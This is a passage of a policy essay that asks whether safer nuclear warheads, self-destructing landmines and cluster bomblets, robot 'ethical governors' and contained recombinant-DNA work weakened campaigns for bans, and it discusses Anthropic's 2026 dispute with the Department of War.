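O'Leary decided that neither safety nor reliability required any tests. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, but President Clinton took her side. In a radio address on 3 July, he said more tests could bring "some additional improvements in safety and reliability", but he thought these benefits were outweighed by the harm of encouraging other countries to test and weakening American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

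Von Hippel is not a neutral witness. He had written a memo against testing, and he was describing a meeting he had attended 26 years earlier. But he quotes Miller on the content of the proposals, and Miller had presented them for Livermore and emailed him a similar list in 2019.

The safety argument failed largely because people who understood warheads could examine it in detail. O'Leary couldn't judge the proposals alone, and von Hippel didn't trust his own knowledge of weapons design, so he suggested that she invite Kidder, who had learned about warheads at one of the laboratories he was now contradicting. Someone who refused to have anything to do with nuclear weapons could have campaigned for a ban, but would have found it much harder to show Congress that safety needed about 10 tests rather than 100.

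Kidder's analysis alone was not enough to stop the tests. The Cold War had ended, Russia had stopped testing, and Democrats who wanted a ban controlled Congress. The Navy's veto removed the one test that was clearly about safety. Under a president who wanted to continue testing, the same analysis might have achieved little.

It seems unlikely that a ban would have come much sooner if nobody had looked for safety faults. The laboratory directors raised the issue before Congress appointed Drell's panel, and opponents of a ban already had two older arguments. Congress also passed the moratorium less than two years after the panel reported. But the panel gave those opponents a respected source, which they were still citing in 1995.

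### Paying for a world without tests

Al Narath, Sandia's director, suggested a deal at the meeting with O'Leary. Von Hippel recalled him saying, in effect, that the laboratories could accept an end to testing if they got as much money for not testing as they had been getting for testing. The result was stockpile stewardship, a programme for maintaining warheads without nuclear explosions.

Under stewardship, scientists take warheads apart to look for ageing and replace worn components. They simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers and check the simulations against laboratory experiments. In a subcritical experiment, for example, they use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories' directors report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

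The White House protected a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme. Each weapons laboratory director also named the facilities his laboratory would need for him to support a test ban. Livermore's choice was the most expensive, a $3.5 billion building with 192 lasers.

There was still disagreement over whether the treaty should allow very small explosions. In 1995, Drell chaired a study of the issue by JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government. In the summary of *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) expressed high confidence in the safety and reliability of the warheads that the country planned to keep, based on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern warhead types.

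Nuclear tests with yields of up to 500 tons of TNT could help scientists check how a warhead's first stage ignites, but the country would have to keep testing as parts aged and factories replaced them. A treaty that allowed these tests would limit the size of explosions rather than ban them completely. Some officials wanted much smaller tests, with yields below four pounds of TNT, but these had little value for checking the performance of existing weapons.

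The study concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban, provided the government steadily supported stewardship and was ready to withdraw from the treaty if a serious fault appeared that only a test could resolve. It also assumed that the country intended to keep a credible nuclear deterrent.

On 4 August 1995, a senator read from the study's summary in a debate to argue for funding very small tests. The Senate voted 56 to 44 to fund them. The Energy Department published the full summary the same day, and a week later Clinton announced that he would negotiate a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

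*Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* (Spring, 1995), a critique published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused Drell of reversing himself. According to Spring, the 1990 panel had found that tests were necessary, and it was unclear why its chairman now thought otherwise. This overstates the panel's findings. The panel hadn't assessed the need for tests, although some of its recommendations implied them. By 1995, the government had also retired or withdrawn many of the weapons that had worried the panel.

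The 1990 panel had been troubled by the lack of insensitive explosive on Trident missiles, and five years later Trident warheads still didn't have it. The JASON study called the arsenal safe "in the context of explicit military requirements", which included the Navy's wish for light warheads. When the government later refurbished those warheads, it again used conventional explosive. The Navy did reduce the danger by having crews attach the warheads only after lowering a missile into its launch tube, so a dropped missile could no longer set them off.

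Despite the money, the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. One reason was doubt that warheads could be maintained without tests, but opponents also thought that other countries would cheat. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that the 1992 law no longer forbids American tests, because several countries have tested since the 1996 deadline. Successive presidents have continued the moratorium as a policy.

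### Did stewardship entrench the arsenal?

Some opponents of nuclear weapons thought that too much had been conceded to win the laboratories' support. Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues argued in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (1995) that the new experiments threatened compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Building laboratories to maintain warheads for decades suggests that a country doesn't plan to give them up.

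Others doubted that the scientists who approved stewardship were independent. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a review of JASON's earlier study of the programme, Mello (1995) pointed out that many of the group, including Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department. The department hadn't asked the group which projects were essential or whether the benefits justified the cost, so Congress could learn little about either from their approval. This criticism applies less strongly to the 1995 study on testing, which rejected explosions that parts of the government wanted.

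Spending on warheads had been falling since the end of the Cold War, but the decline stopped in 1995, when stewardship began. By 2019, spending was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 percent and the United States had introduced no new designs. Von Hippel thinks it would be unfair to blame stewardship for all of the growth, and he attributes some of it to bad management. He adds that the laser project helped Livermore survive when some officials considered the laboratory redundant.

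Stewardship thus seems to have done more to preserve the institutions that make nuclear weapons than the number of weapons. It also closed off one possible route to disarmament, in which the arsenal would become unreliable without tests. In 1995, Spring opened his attack on the test ban with a warning by Senator Strom Thurmond that America might stop being a nuclear power early in the next century. Spring argued that the country couldn't maintain a reliable arsenal without tests, a prediction that an abolitionist could have welcomed.

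If that prediction was right, making the arsenal dependable without tests helped the test ban but made abolition through neglect less likely. However, very few senators would have voted for a ban they knew would let the arsenal decay, and generals who lost confidence in their warheads could have demanded new tests. Abolitionists who objected to stewardship probably gave up less than they thought by accepting it.

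### Drell's later campaign

Drell advised on nuclear weapons from a post at Stanford University, whereas Rotblat left the bomb project and Bethe returned to weapons work he opposed. Drell's 1990 panel needed the laboratories' cooperation, and Richard Garwin, in *Sid Drell’s Contributions to Arms Control and Strategic Stability* (2019), credits the panel with building trust that lasted through the end of testing. Garwin was a friend of Drell's and a co-author of the 1995 study, so his account is generous, but the laboratories did work with Drell on stewardship for years afterward.

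Drell told the historian Mary Palevsky in 2004 that he supported the test ban because it would help keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and hostile governments (Palevsky 2007, *Interview with Sidney Drell*). He said this required help from countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and those countries expected the nuclear powers to stop testing in return. He thought stewardship had made him more confident in the existing arsenal since 1995.

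Drell was much less happy about one proposal for a less destructive weapon, a nuclear "bunker buster" that the Bush administration was considering. It would burrow into the ground before exploding, so that a smaller bomb could destroy a buried target. Its supporters said it would do less damage to the surroundings. Drell called that the "insidious part" of the idea, because people might then see the weapon as more usable. He said that even a one-kiloton explosion 50 feet underground would throw out about a million cubic feet of radioactive debris, and that using any nuclear weapon could start a much larger war. He also suspected the proposal was partly an excuse to resume testing.

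Drell therefore supported preventing accidents with nuclear weapons but opposed designing them to kill fewer civilians in war. These positions are consistent because the promise of fewer civilian deaths might give a president a new reason to use a bomb, while a fire-resistant pit does not.

In 2006, Drell and George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's former secretary of state, organised a conference at Stanford on the twentieth anniversary of the Reykjavik summit. At the summit, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but failed to agree. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in January 2007, Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn called for a world without nuclear weapons and listed steps towards it, including ratifying the test ban and better protecting existing weapons and materials.

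The campaign shows that a long career in weapons safety hadn't reconciled Drell to the weapons. It began 16 years after his panel, so it isn't evidence that he was already working for abolition when he was trying to make warheads safer. His safety work also didn't damage his credibility with the former officials he needed as allies. All four people who signed the article had held senior positions in national security, and an adviser who had always refused to work on nuclear weapons would probably have had much more trouble recruiting them.

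### Testing policy in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, President Trump revived the prospect of American tests by saying that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he didn't expect explosive tests, according to *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* (McKenzie, 2025). On 31 October, the United States cast the only vote against an annual United Nations resolution supporting the test ban, the Arms Control Association reported.

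Trump's nominees to run the nuclear weapons agency had told the Senate that spring that they saw no need for tests. One of them, Vice Admiral Scott Pappano, said he wouldn't advocate testing "based on the amount of data we have", according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. In November 2025, Siegfried Hecker, who had run Los Alamos when the laboratories accepted stewardship, also argued against new tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, he reasoned that the United States' rivals would gain more from a return to testing, because it has held far more tests than Russia or China and has better computers.

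On 14 January 2026, the world passed its longest period without a known nuclear explosion since 1945, a little over eight years and four months by Spaulding's count (2026, *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*). Soon afterwards, the United States accused China of holding a very small test in June 2020. If that is true, the latest gap between explosions was only about five and a half years, which isn't a record. In August, the UN's disarmament chief warned that even considering new tests was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

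By 9 October 2026, the United States had not resumed testing, but Trump had not withdrawn his threat to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, preparing a test would take two to three years. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures on the treaty, which still hasn't taken effect because nine of the countries that must ratify it haven't, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

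The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes requiring the government to certify a technical need before it resumes tests. Officials would have to say what a test was for, as the 1992 law required. The rule would be a good defence against another vague argument about safety, but Trump's stated reason for resuming tests is what Russia and China are doing, and proof that American warheads are safe doesn't address that.

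Better detection might help a test ban. The treaty's monitoring stations can't settle the American accusation against China because the seismic data are inconclusive, and inspectors can't visit the site on short notice until the treaty takes effect. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on technical checks at their test sites in the meantime. On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off a large chemical explosion underground at the Nevada site where the country once tested its nuclear bombs. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains the American warheads, said the experiment would improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions.

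## Did safer mines, cluster bombs and military robots weaken the case for bans?

The dispute over nuclear testing was mostly about accidents. Governments came closer to giving opponents of landmines and cluster bombs what they wanted by offering versions that would hurt fewer civilians. If they worked as promised, much of the case for a ban would disappear, so campaigners had to show that the new versions either didn't work or weren't enough.

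### Mines that destroy themselves

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on or comes near it, and an ordinary one can stay dangerous for decades. To shorten that time, engineers have designed self-destructing mines, which blow themselves up after a set period, and self-deactivating mines, which stop working when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) sets standards for self-destruction and self-deactivation. When an army scatters mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the back-up must therefore disable at least 99 percent of those.

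In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States scattered 117,634 mines with both features over Kuwait and Iraq, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers New US Landmine Policy* (2020). If the mines had only just met the later standards, about 11,800 would have remained unexploded after 30 days, and about 118 would still have worked after 120 days.

The protocol also allows longer-lasting mines if soldiers lay them in a marked area, fence and guard it, and clear it before they leave.

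### Why the Ottawa Treaty has no exemption

These standards were a compromise, because every state in the talks had to agree to them, including the heaviest users of mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how campaigners and a group of smaller countries bypassed that process. In October 1996, five months after the protocol was agreed, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban in Ottawa fourteen months later. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, promising "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines.

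During the negotiations, the United States asked for an exemption for self-destructing mines but didn't get one. Human Rights Watch, which chairs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, gives several reasons for refusing the exemption. If a mine is set to self-destruct after three weeks, a child can set it off during that time as easily as a soldier can. People nearby don't know when it will explode. Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of these mines in minutes, with little precision. Deminers then have to treat every unexploded mine as live because they can't tell from the outside whether it has deactivated.

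The organisation also argues that armies use so many of these mines that they could endanger civilians more than ordinary mines laid by hand. This is hard to believe of the long-term danger, because an army would have to lay about a thousand times as many mines that met the protocol's standard to leave the same number working after four months. The argument is stronger for the first 30 days, when most of the mines may still be live, and for the work of clearing them. If an army lays ten times as many mines and a tenth of them fail to self-destruct, deminers have as many to remove as they would with ordinary mines.

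Safer mines dealt with only part of the case for a ban, since they can still kill or injure a refugee who crosses a minefield during the fighting.

The 1996 landmine standards did not make governments less willing to go further, the way a minister's safety standards might. The ban followed 19 months later, partly because of disappointment with the standards.

### How the United States justified staying out

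According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), the main American argument for staying out of the treaty was at first that the country needed mines in Korea. President Clinton still set a goal of joining by 2006. In 2004 the Bush administration dropped that goal and ruled out the use of mines that lacked self-destruct and self-deactivation features. President Obama later restored the goal and limited the use of anti-personnel mines to Korea.

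In 2020 the Trump administration allowed commanders to use mines anywhere if the mines had both features. The Washington Times (2020) reported officials' estimate that an American anti-personnel mine had a 6 in 1 million chance of staying active beyond its set time. At that rate, probably no more than one of the mines scattered in 1991 would have stayed active. But the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* points out that the United States last made such mines in 1997, and that their failure rates are now unpredictable and often unknown.

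President Biden brought back tighter limits in 2022, then agreed in late 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. In December 2025, Pete Hegseth, head of the defence department (now the Department of War), cancelled Biden's policy and ordered a new one within 90 days. The interim rules (Department of War, 2025) set no geographic limits and let regional commanders decide when to use mines, but every mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days. The department argued that mines which reliably do so "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks".

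Self-destruct features gave American officials an argument for keeping mines, but American forces used them less than the policy allowed. Between 1991 and the 2020 announcement, they are known to have used one anti-personnel mine, in Afghanistan in 2002. Human Rights Watch credits the treaty's stigma for this restraint, but American commanders had also worried during the Gulf War that the mines would slow or kill their own troops.

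An exemption might have brought the United States into the treaty, but it would also have given international approval to the mines the country already owned. Campaigners refused, which kept those mines under the same stigma as the rest. The American rule against long-lasting mines still helps civilians if war comes, because mines that American troops lay are less likely to remain dangerous for years.

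### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, but the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this. Landmines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and at least 84 percent of them were civilians.

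Safer mines don't seem to have caused the withdrawals. Lithuania says in its official notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025) that mines would slow an invading army and that Russia uses them anyway. The notice doesn't mention self-destruct features. Lithuania promises to fence and mark minefields, record where they are and clear them promptly after a war, and it remains bound by the 1996 protocol.

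The two agreements therefore work like a duty and its contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when the duty is broken. One forbids using mines, and the other requires anyone who uses them anyway to fence them and record where they are. If opponents had blocked the protocol because it made mines look acceptable, there would now be one less rule to hold Lithuania to.

Lithuania made an additional argument when it left the treaty on cluster bombs a year earlier. Its notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024) also put security first, but added that modern cluster bombs had "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct features" that reduced the danger to civilians. Other governments negotiating the treaty in 2007 had made much the same claim, and researchers had checked it.

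### Counting duds in Lebanon

A cluster bomb or shell opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. In the 2007 talks, several governments wanted to ban only bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism, or only those with a failure rate above a limit such as 1 percent.

Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. As it falls, a ribbon unscrews the firing pin and the bomblet's spin pushes a slide into the armed position, which lights a 15-second delay fuse. The bomblet should explode on impact. If it doesn't, the delay fuse should set it off a few seconds later. Many of the states that owned M85s said fewer than 1 percent failed in tests. British commanders who fired them in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent.

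In *M85* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined how M85 bomblets had performed in Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah in southern Lebanon. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked on cluster bombs for the charity Norwegian People's Aid. They confirmed 19 places where Israel had fired M85s and studied six in detail. Trained teams searched for duds on and below the surface, while the researchers used empty shells and other parts to work out how many shells, each holding 49 bomblets, had opened there.

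Three sites gave firm results, which the table compares with tests that Norway held in 2006.

| Place | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range | 192 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| East of Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | 10% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 12% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12% |

King and colleagues concluded that about 10 percent of M85s probably failed in Lebanon. Their estimate left out shells that hadn't opened properly, three of which scattered another 43 duds at Bafliyah.

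The sample is small and isn't random. Clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds, so the study would have missed any shells that left none. Even allowing for this, the results don't fit the 1 percent claim. If each bomblet had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about six shells in ten would leave no duds and the rest would leave an average of 1.3. The eight shells in Lebanon left more than five each.

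The M85 still did better than the older American bomblets that Israel mostly used. The centre coordinating clearance in southern Lebanon thought a quarter of the bomblets had failed, which would mean a million duds if Israel fired four million, as media reports suggested. At the M85's failure rate there would have been 400,000 duds, and at a 1 percent rate, 40,000. A switch to M85s might therefore have cut the number of duds by more than half. King and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct mechanism and how much from newer, better-made parts.

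The self-destruct fuse couldn't work until the bomblet had armed, and it used the same detonator as the main fuse. About half of the duds in Lebanon had armed, so both fuses had failed. The rest never armed and therefore couldn't self-destruct.

Norway's tests had largely hidden these problems because the bomblets landed on hard, flat gravel, where the main fuse nearly always worked. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets depended on the self-destruct mechanism, and it worked in 26 of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11 percent. The mechanism also made clearance harder, because it gave each dud a second way to explode. Bomb disposal workers can often make an older bomblet safe by pushing its slide back in, but the M85's design prevents this.

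### What the cluster bomb treaty allows

The study appeared in December 2007, five months before governments agreed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Norwegian People's Aid says the study informed the negotiations, which ended with no general exemption for self-destructing bomblets. The charity had campaigned on the issue, and Norway's foreign ministry, which paid for the study, was leading the talks, so neither was neutral about the weapon. But Norway also owned M85s, and a good result would have let it keep them. It had trusted the figures it had in 2004, when it announced that it would accept no failure rate above 1 percent.

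The negotiators could use the study because the case for an exemption rested on a failure rate that could be checked. Checking it, like Ray Kidder's work on nuclear testing, required technical knowledge and cooperation from the military. A rate near 1 percent in Lebanon would have strengthened the case for an exemption, although King and colleagues argued that even this rate would leave far too many duds. They also thought a treaty based on failure rates would be impossible to enforce. Tests on gravel are poor evidence of how bomblets perform on soft ground or in thick vegetation, and a test of 10,000 bomblets may be too small to prove a rate below 1 percent.

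The convention exempts a weapon that releases several explosive charges if it contains fewer than ten and each charge weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. A shell with 49 M85s fails on number and weight alone. Negotiators accepted safety features as part of an exemption, but combined them with limits that an inspector can check without firing the weapon.

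The ban also covered other self-destructing bomblets. Borrie (2009) notes in *Unacceptable Harm* that France withdrew one of its own from service in connection with signing the convention.

After Lithuania left, Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no cluster weapon on sale or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It also gives an example of why the number of duds matters more than the failure rate. If a tenth of explosives fail, 500 missiles with one warhead each leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles with 950 bomblets each leave 47,500. Lithuania's notice named no weapon and gave no failure rate, so there was nothing specific to test.

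### A governor for armed robots

Armies had used landmines and cluster bombs for decades before governments argued over safer versions, but the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a safety feature for a weapon that barely existed. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he described an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack a robot was about to make and block unlawful ones.

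The governor is software that compares a proposed attack with rules taken from the laws of war and the robot's orders. The robot may fire only if its orders require the attack and no rule forbids it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for the weapon and aiming point that would cause the least. If the harm would still be out of proportion to the military gain, the governor blocks the shot. In one simulation, a robot aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered at a cemetery, and the governor stops it from firing because cemeteries are protected.

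Arkin thought that even imperfect robots might eventually make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers, who can act out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. In a published debate, he wrote that he was "not Pro" such weapons and hoped nobody would ever need them. But he argued that "if humanity persists in entering into warfare", scientists have to find better ways to protect civilians.

Arkin's argument sounds like "don't build it, but if you do, build it safely", but it assumes that wars will continue, not that autonomous weapons will be built. Someone who wants the weapons banned can agree that wars will continue and that civilians need more protection, yet prefer technology that helps human soldiers make better decisions. Arkin also needs to show that robots would do better than soldiers who have that help.

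He supported a moratorium that would keep these weapons off the battlefield until they met international standards, but he opposed a permanent ban because it might prevent research that could save civilians' lives.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nonprofits launched in 2013, wanted a ban. One of its best-known supporters, the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, argued that robots can't reliably tell civilians from fighters. A camera may detect a person holding a metal object, but telling whether he is a farmer with a tool or a fighter with a rifle can require knowledge of the place and its people. The governor doesn't solve this problem, since it applies rules to data from the robot's sensors and databases. In the cemetery simulation, the software needed data showing that the fighters were standing in a cemetery.

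Sharkey and the campaign had other objections that better sensors wouldn't remove. If a robot kills the wrong person, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, and many campaigners think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a human being. These objections make their case less vulnerable to safety work than the case against cluster bombs, but campaigners then have to persuade people who care mainly about the number of deaths. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* criticizes supporters of a ban for mostly ignoring the possibility of moral gains. It considers Arkin's argument the best case for such gains but concedes that parts of his design are dated.

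No army had used a governor in war, so nobody could count its mistakes in the field as King and colleagues had counted duds. That left Arkin's claim unproven but hard to refute. Governments that opposed a ban could point to benefits that might arrive later. In 2018, for example, the United States gave the UN talks a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons technology, whose examples included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves.

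Arkin's moratorium would partly prevent this use of his argument, because developers would have to prove the benefits before anyone deployed the weapons. A government that quotes his hopes for the technology but rejects the moratorium leaves out a major part of his advice.

### Anthropic's refusal and its offer

In early 2026, Anthropic also refused to allow autonomous weapons for the time being but offered to help improve them. Its contracts with the American military barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Hegseth demanded an end to both restrictions by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February, and threatened otherwise to stop using the company's products and possibly penalise it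 further.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused the day before the deadline. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to them because the best current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them and the necessary oversight and safeguards didn't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but the department hadn't accepted.

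A more reliable system would remove one of Amodei's main reasons for withholding Claude from autonomous weapons, though it wouldn't make mass surveillance any more democratic. His position on the weapons amounts to "build it safely or not at all", which isn't support for a ban. For somebody who does want a ban, the research he offered is risky safety work, because if it succeeded, its main effect might be to win acceptance for a weapon that his company now refuses to supply.

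The refusal was more useful to campaigners. A leading developer had said publicly that its technology wasn't good enough for this purpose, even as the department threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and force it to remove the restrictions. Military customers could dismiss doubts about reliability more easily when they came from an activist than when they came from a supplier.

### Talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

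Formal UN discussion of autonomous weapons began in 2013. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, mentions a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of an arms race. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the 1996 mines protocol, and every state again has to agree.

In 2023, the convention's members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, but didn't decide whether it would be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. Autonomous weapons were back on the agenda in Geneva in autumn 2026, according to Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, but no treaty banning them is in force.

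Campaigners could leave the Geneva talks and seek a treaty among willing countries, as they did for mines and cluster bombs. But the United States, China and Russia never joined the Ottawa Treaty on mines. If they also stayed out of a treaty banning autonomous weapons, it would not bind three of the countries best able to build such weapons.

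## Did making risky biology safer bring moratoria to an end?

Campaigners against landmines refused to accept a safer mine in place of a ban, but the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974 planned to resume them once they could contain the risk. One of them built a bacterium for that purpose. Later disputes in biology went differently because many of the people who wanted a halt didn't think containment was enough.

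### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an early plan to make some. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began working towards putting DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that an escaped strain might spread cancer, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

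In 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues to put off certain experiments (*A Controversy On Tape*). *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* says the voluntary halt was meant to last until an international conference had assessed the risks. One worry was that most people doing this work were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists at handling dangerous organisms.

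When the conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments that the halt was supposed to prevent. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant, asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

The participants agreed that scientists should plan containment into each experiment from the start and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment would be both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, using organisms that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments could go ahead on these terms, but the most dangerous would still have to wait.

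### Roy Curtiss and χ1776

Roy Curtiss, a microbial geneticist at the University of Alabama, had accepted the halt and urged his colleagues to be even more cautious. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, he proposed at Asilomar that the standard laboratory *E. coli* be replaced with a weakened mutant that would quickly destroy itself if it escaped, and he volunteered to make it. He named the mutant χ1776 (chi-1776) after the upcoming bicentennial of American independence.

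Ordinary *E. coli* makes its own diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall, and its own thymine, one of the four bases in DNA. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* explains that χ1776 can make neither, so scientists have to supply both. A growing cell can't hold its wall together without the acid and bursts, and it can't copy its DNA without thymine. Animals don't make diaminopimelic acid, so a cell that got into a laboratory worker would be unlikely to find enough of it.

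But bacteria mutate, and a mutant might regain an ability that Curtiss had removed. In his later patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, he recommended either deleting the relevant DNA or disabling the same function twice. If one cell in a million reverses each of two independent faults, only one in a trillion reverses both. Curtiss also wanted the strain to be almost incapable of passing foreign DNA to other microbes, since a dangerous gene could otherwise survive after its host died.

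χ1776 took longer than many people at Asilomar had expected. Almost two years passed between Curtiss's offer and late 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, certified the strain. That summer the NIH had issued rules which let scientists do many experiments in ordinary laboratory *E. coli*. For some riskier ones, they needed a host of which no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. χ1776 was the first to qualify. In 1978 a team at Harvard used it to make bacteria that produced a precursor of rat insulin.

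Scientists agreed in 1975 to end most of the halt because they expected somebody to build a safer bacterium. Much of the less risky work resumed while Curtiss was still building that bacterium, χ1776. Its approval lifted the halt only for the experiments that required such a host.

### Did it remove the danger or only the opposition?

On a favourable reading, safety work ended the halt by removing the reason for it. Berg and his colleagues had asked for time to assess a risk, and containment gave scientists a way to manage it. Containment also helped with Kourilsky's puzzle. In 1979, for example, NIH researchers reported putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice, which didn't become infected.

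By then Curtiss thought he had overestimated the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine, he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules. K-12 is the much-studied laboratory strain from which he had made χ1776. A 1977 Harvard Crimson article gave some of the biological reasons. *E. coli* dies out rather quickly in water, and in the gut a new strain has to compete with strains already well adapted to it. If this is right, most experiments didn't need a crippled bacterium, and χ1776 was useful mainly because it gave people time to learn that.

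On a less favourable reading, the prospect of safety ended the opposition before anyone knew the risks. When the participants at Asilomar agreed to resume work, they didn't yet have a weakened bacterium, NIH rules or results from mice. Most of the fears proved exaggerated, but that doesn't show that the participants had good grounds for resuming in 1975.

Containment also addressed only the objection that organisms might escape. People were asking whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the new methods would lead to the genetic engineering of human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the second question was already common in the American press by the early 1970s. Using bacteria that die outside the laboratory did not address either question. But once scientists had defined the problem as escape, containment was enough to restart the work.

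The second reading is right about the timing, but the decision was more cautious than that reading implies. Scientists kept the most dangerous experiments on hold, and they could have stopped the others again if early results had been alarming. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, after several years of experience. It kept them in some form for nearly half a century, and NIH (2026) proposed replacing them only in August 2026, with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce bureaucracy for low-risk research.

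Curtiss's change of mind can be read in two ways. A critic could say that working on safety made him comfortable with the technology. He had also spent years studying how *E. coli* survives, which gave him good reason to revise his view of whether it would.

Asilomar is a weaker precedent than it first appears for people who want a technology banned, because Berg and his colleagues wanted to do the experiments. They used a moratorium to gain time for safety work and planned to end it.

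### Flu that spreads between ferrets

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Experiments that give an organism new properties are called gain-of-function research, and these were of the disputed kind that may make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible.

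An American advisory board asked the teams to leave important details out of their papers, then changed its mind, and journals published both papers in 2012. In January 2012, flu researchers had agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The halt lasted a year, ending in January 2013, and the US government released new policies for this type of research that February, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The researchers used the halt for debate, and it produced no new safety technology like χ1776.

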